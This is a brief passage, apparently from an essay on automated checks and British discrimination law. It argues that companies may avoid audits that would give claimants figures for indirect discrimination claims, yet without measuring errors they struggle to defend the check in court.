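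A company might also want to avoid an audit, though it is less likely to say so publicly, because the audit would produce the figures a British claimant needs to support a claim of indirect discrimination. But a company that never measured the errors or tried a less harmful alternative will struggle to defend its check in court.
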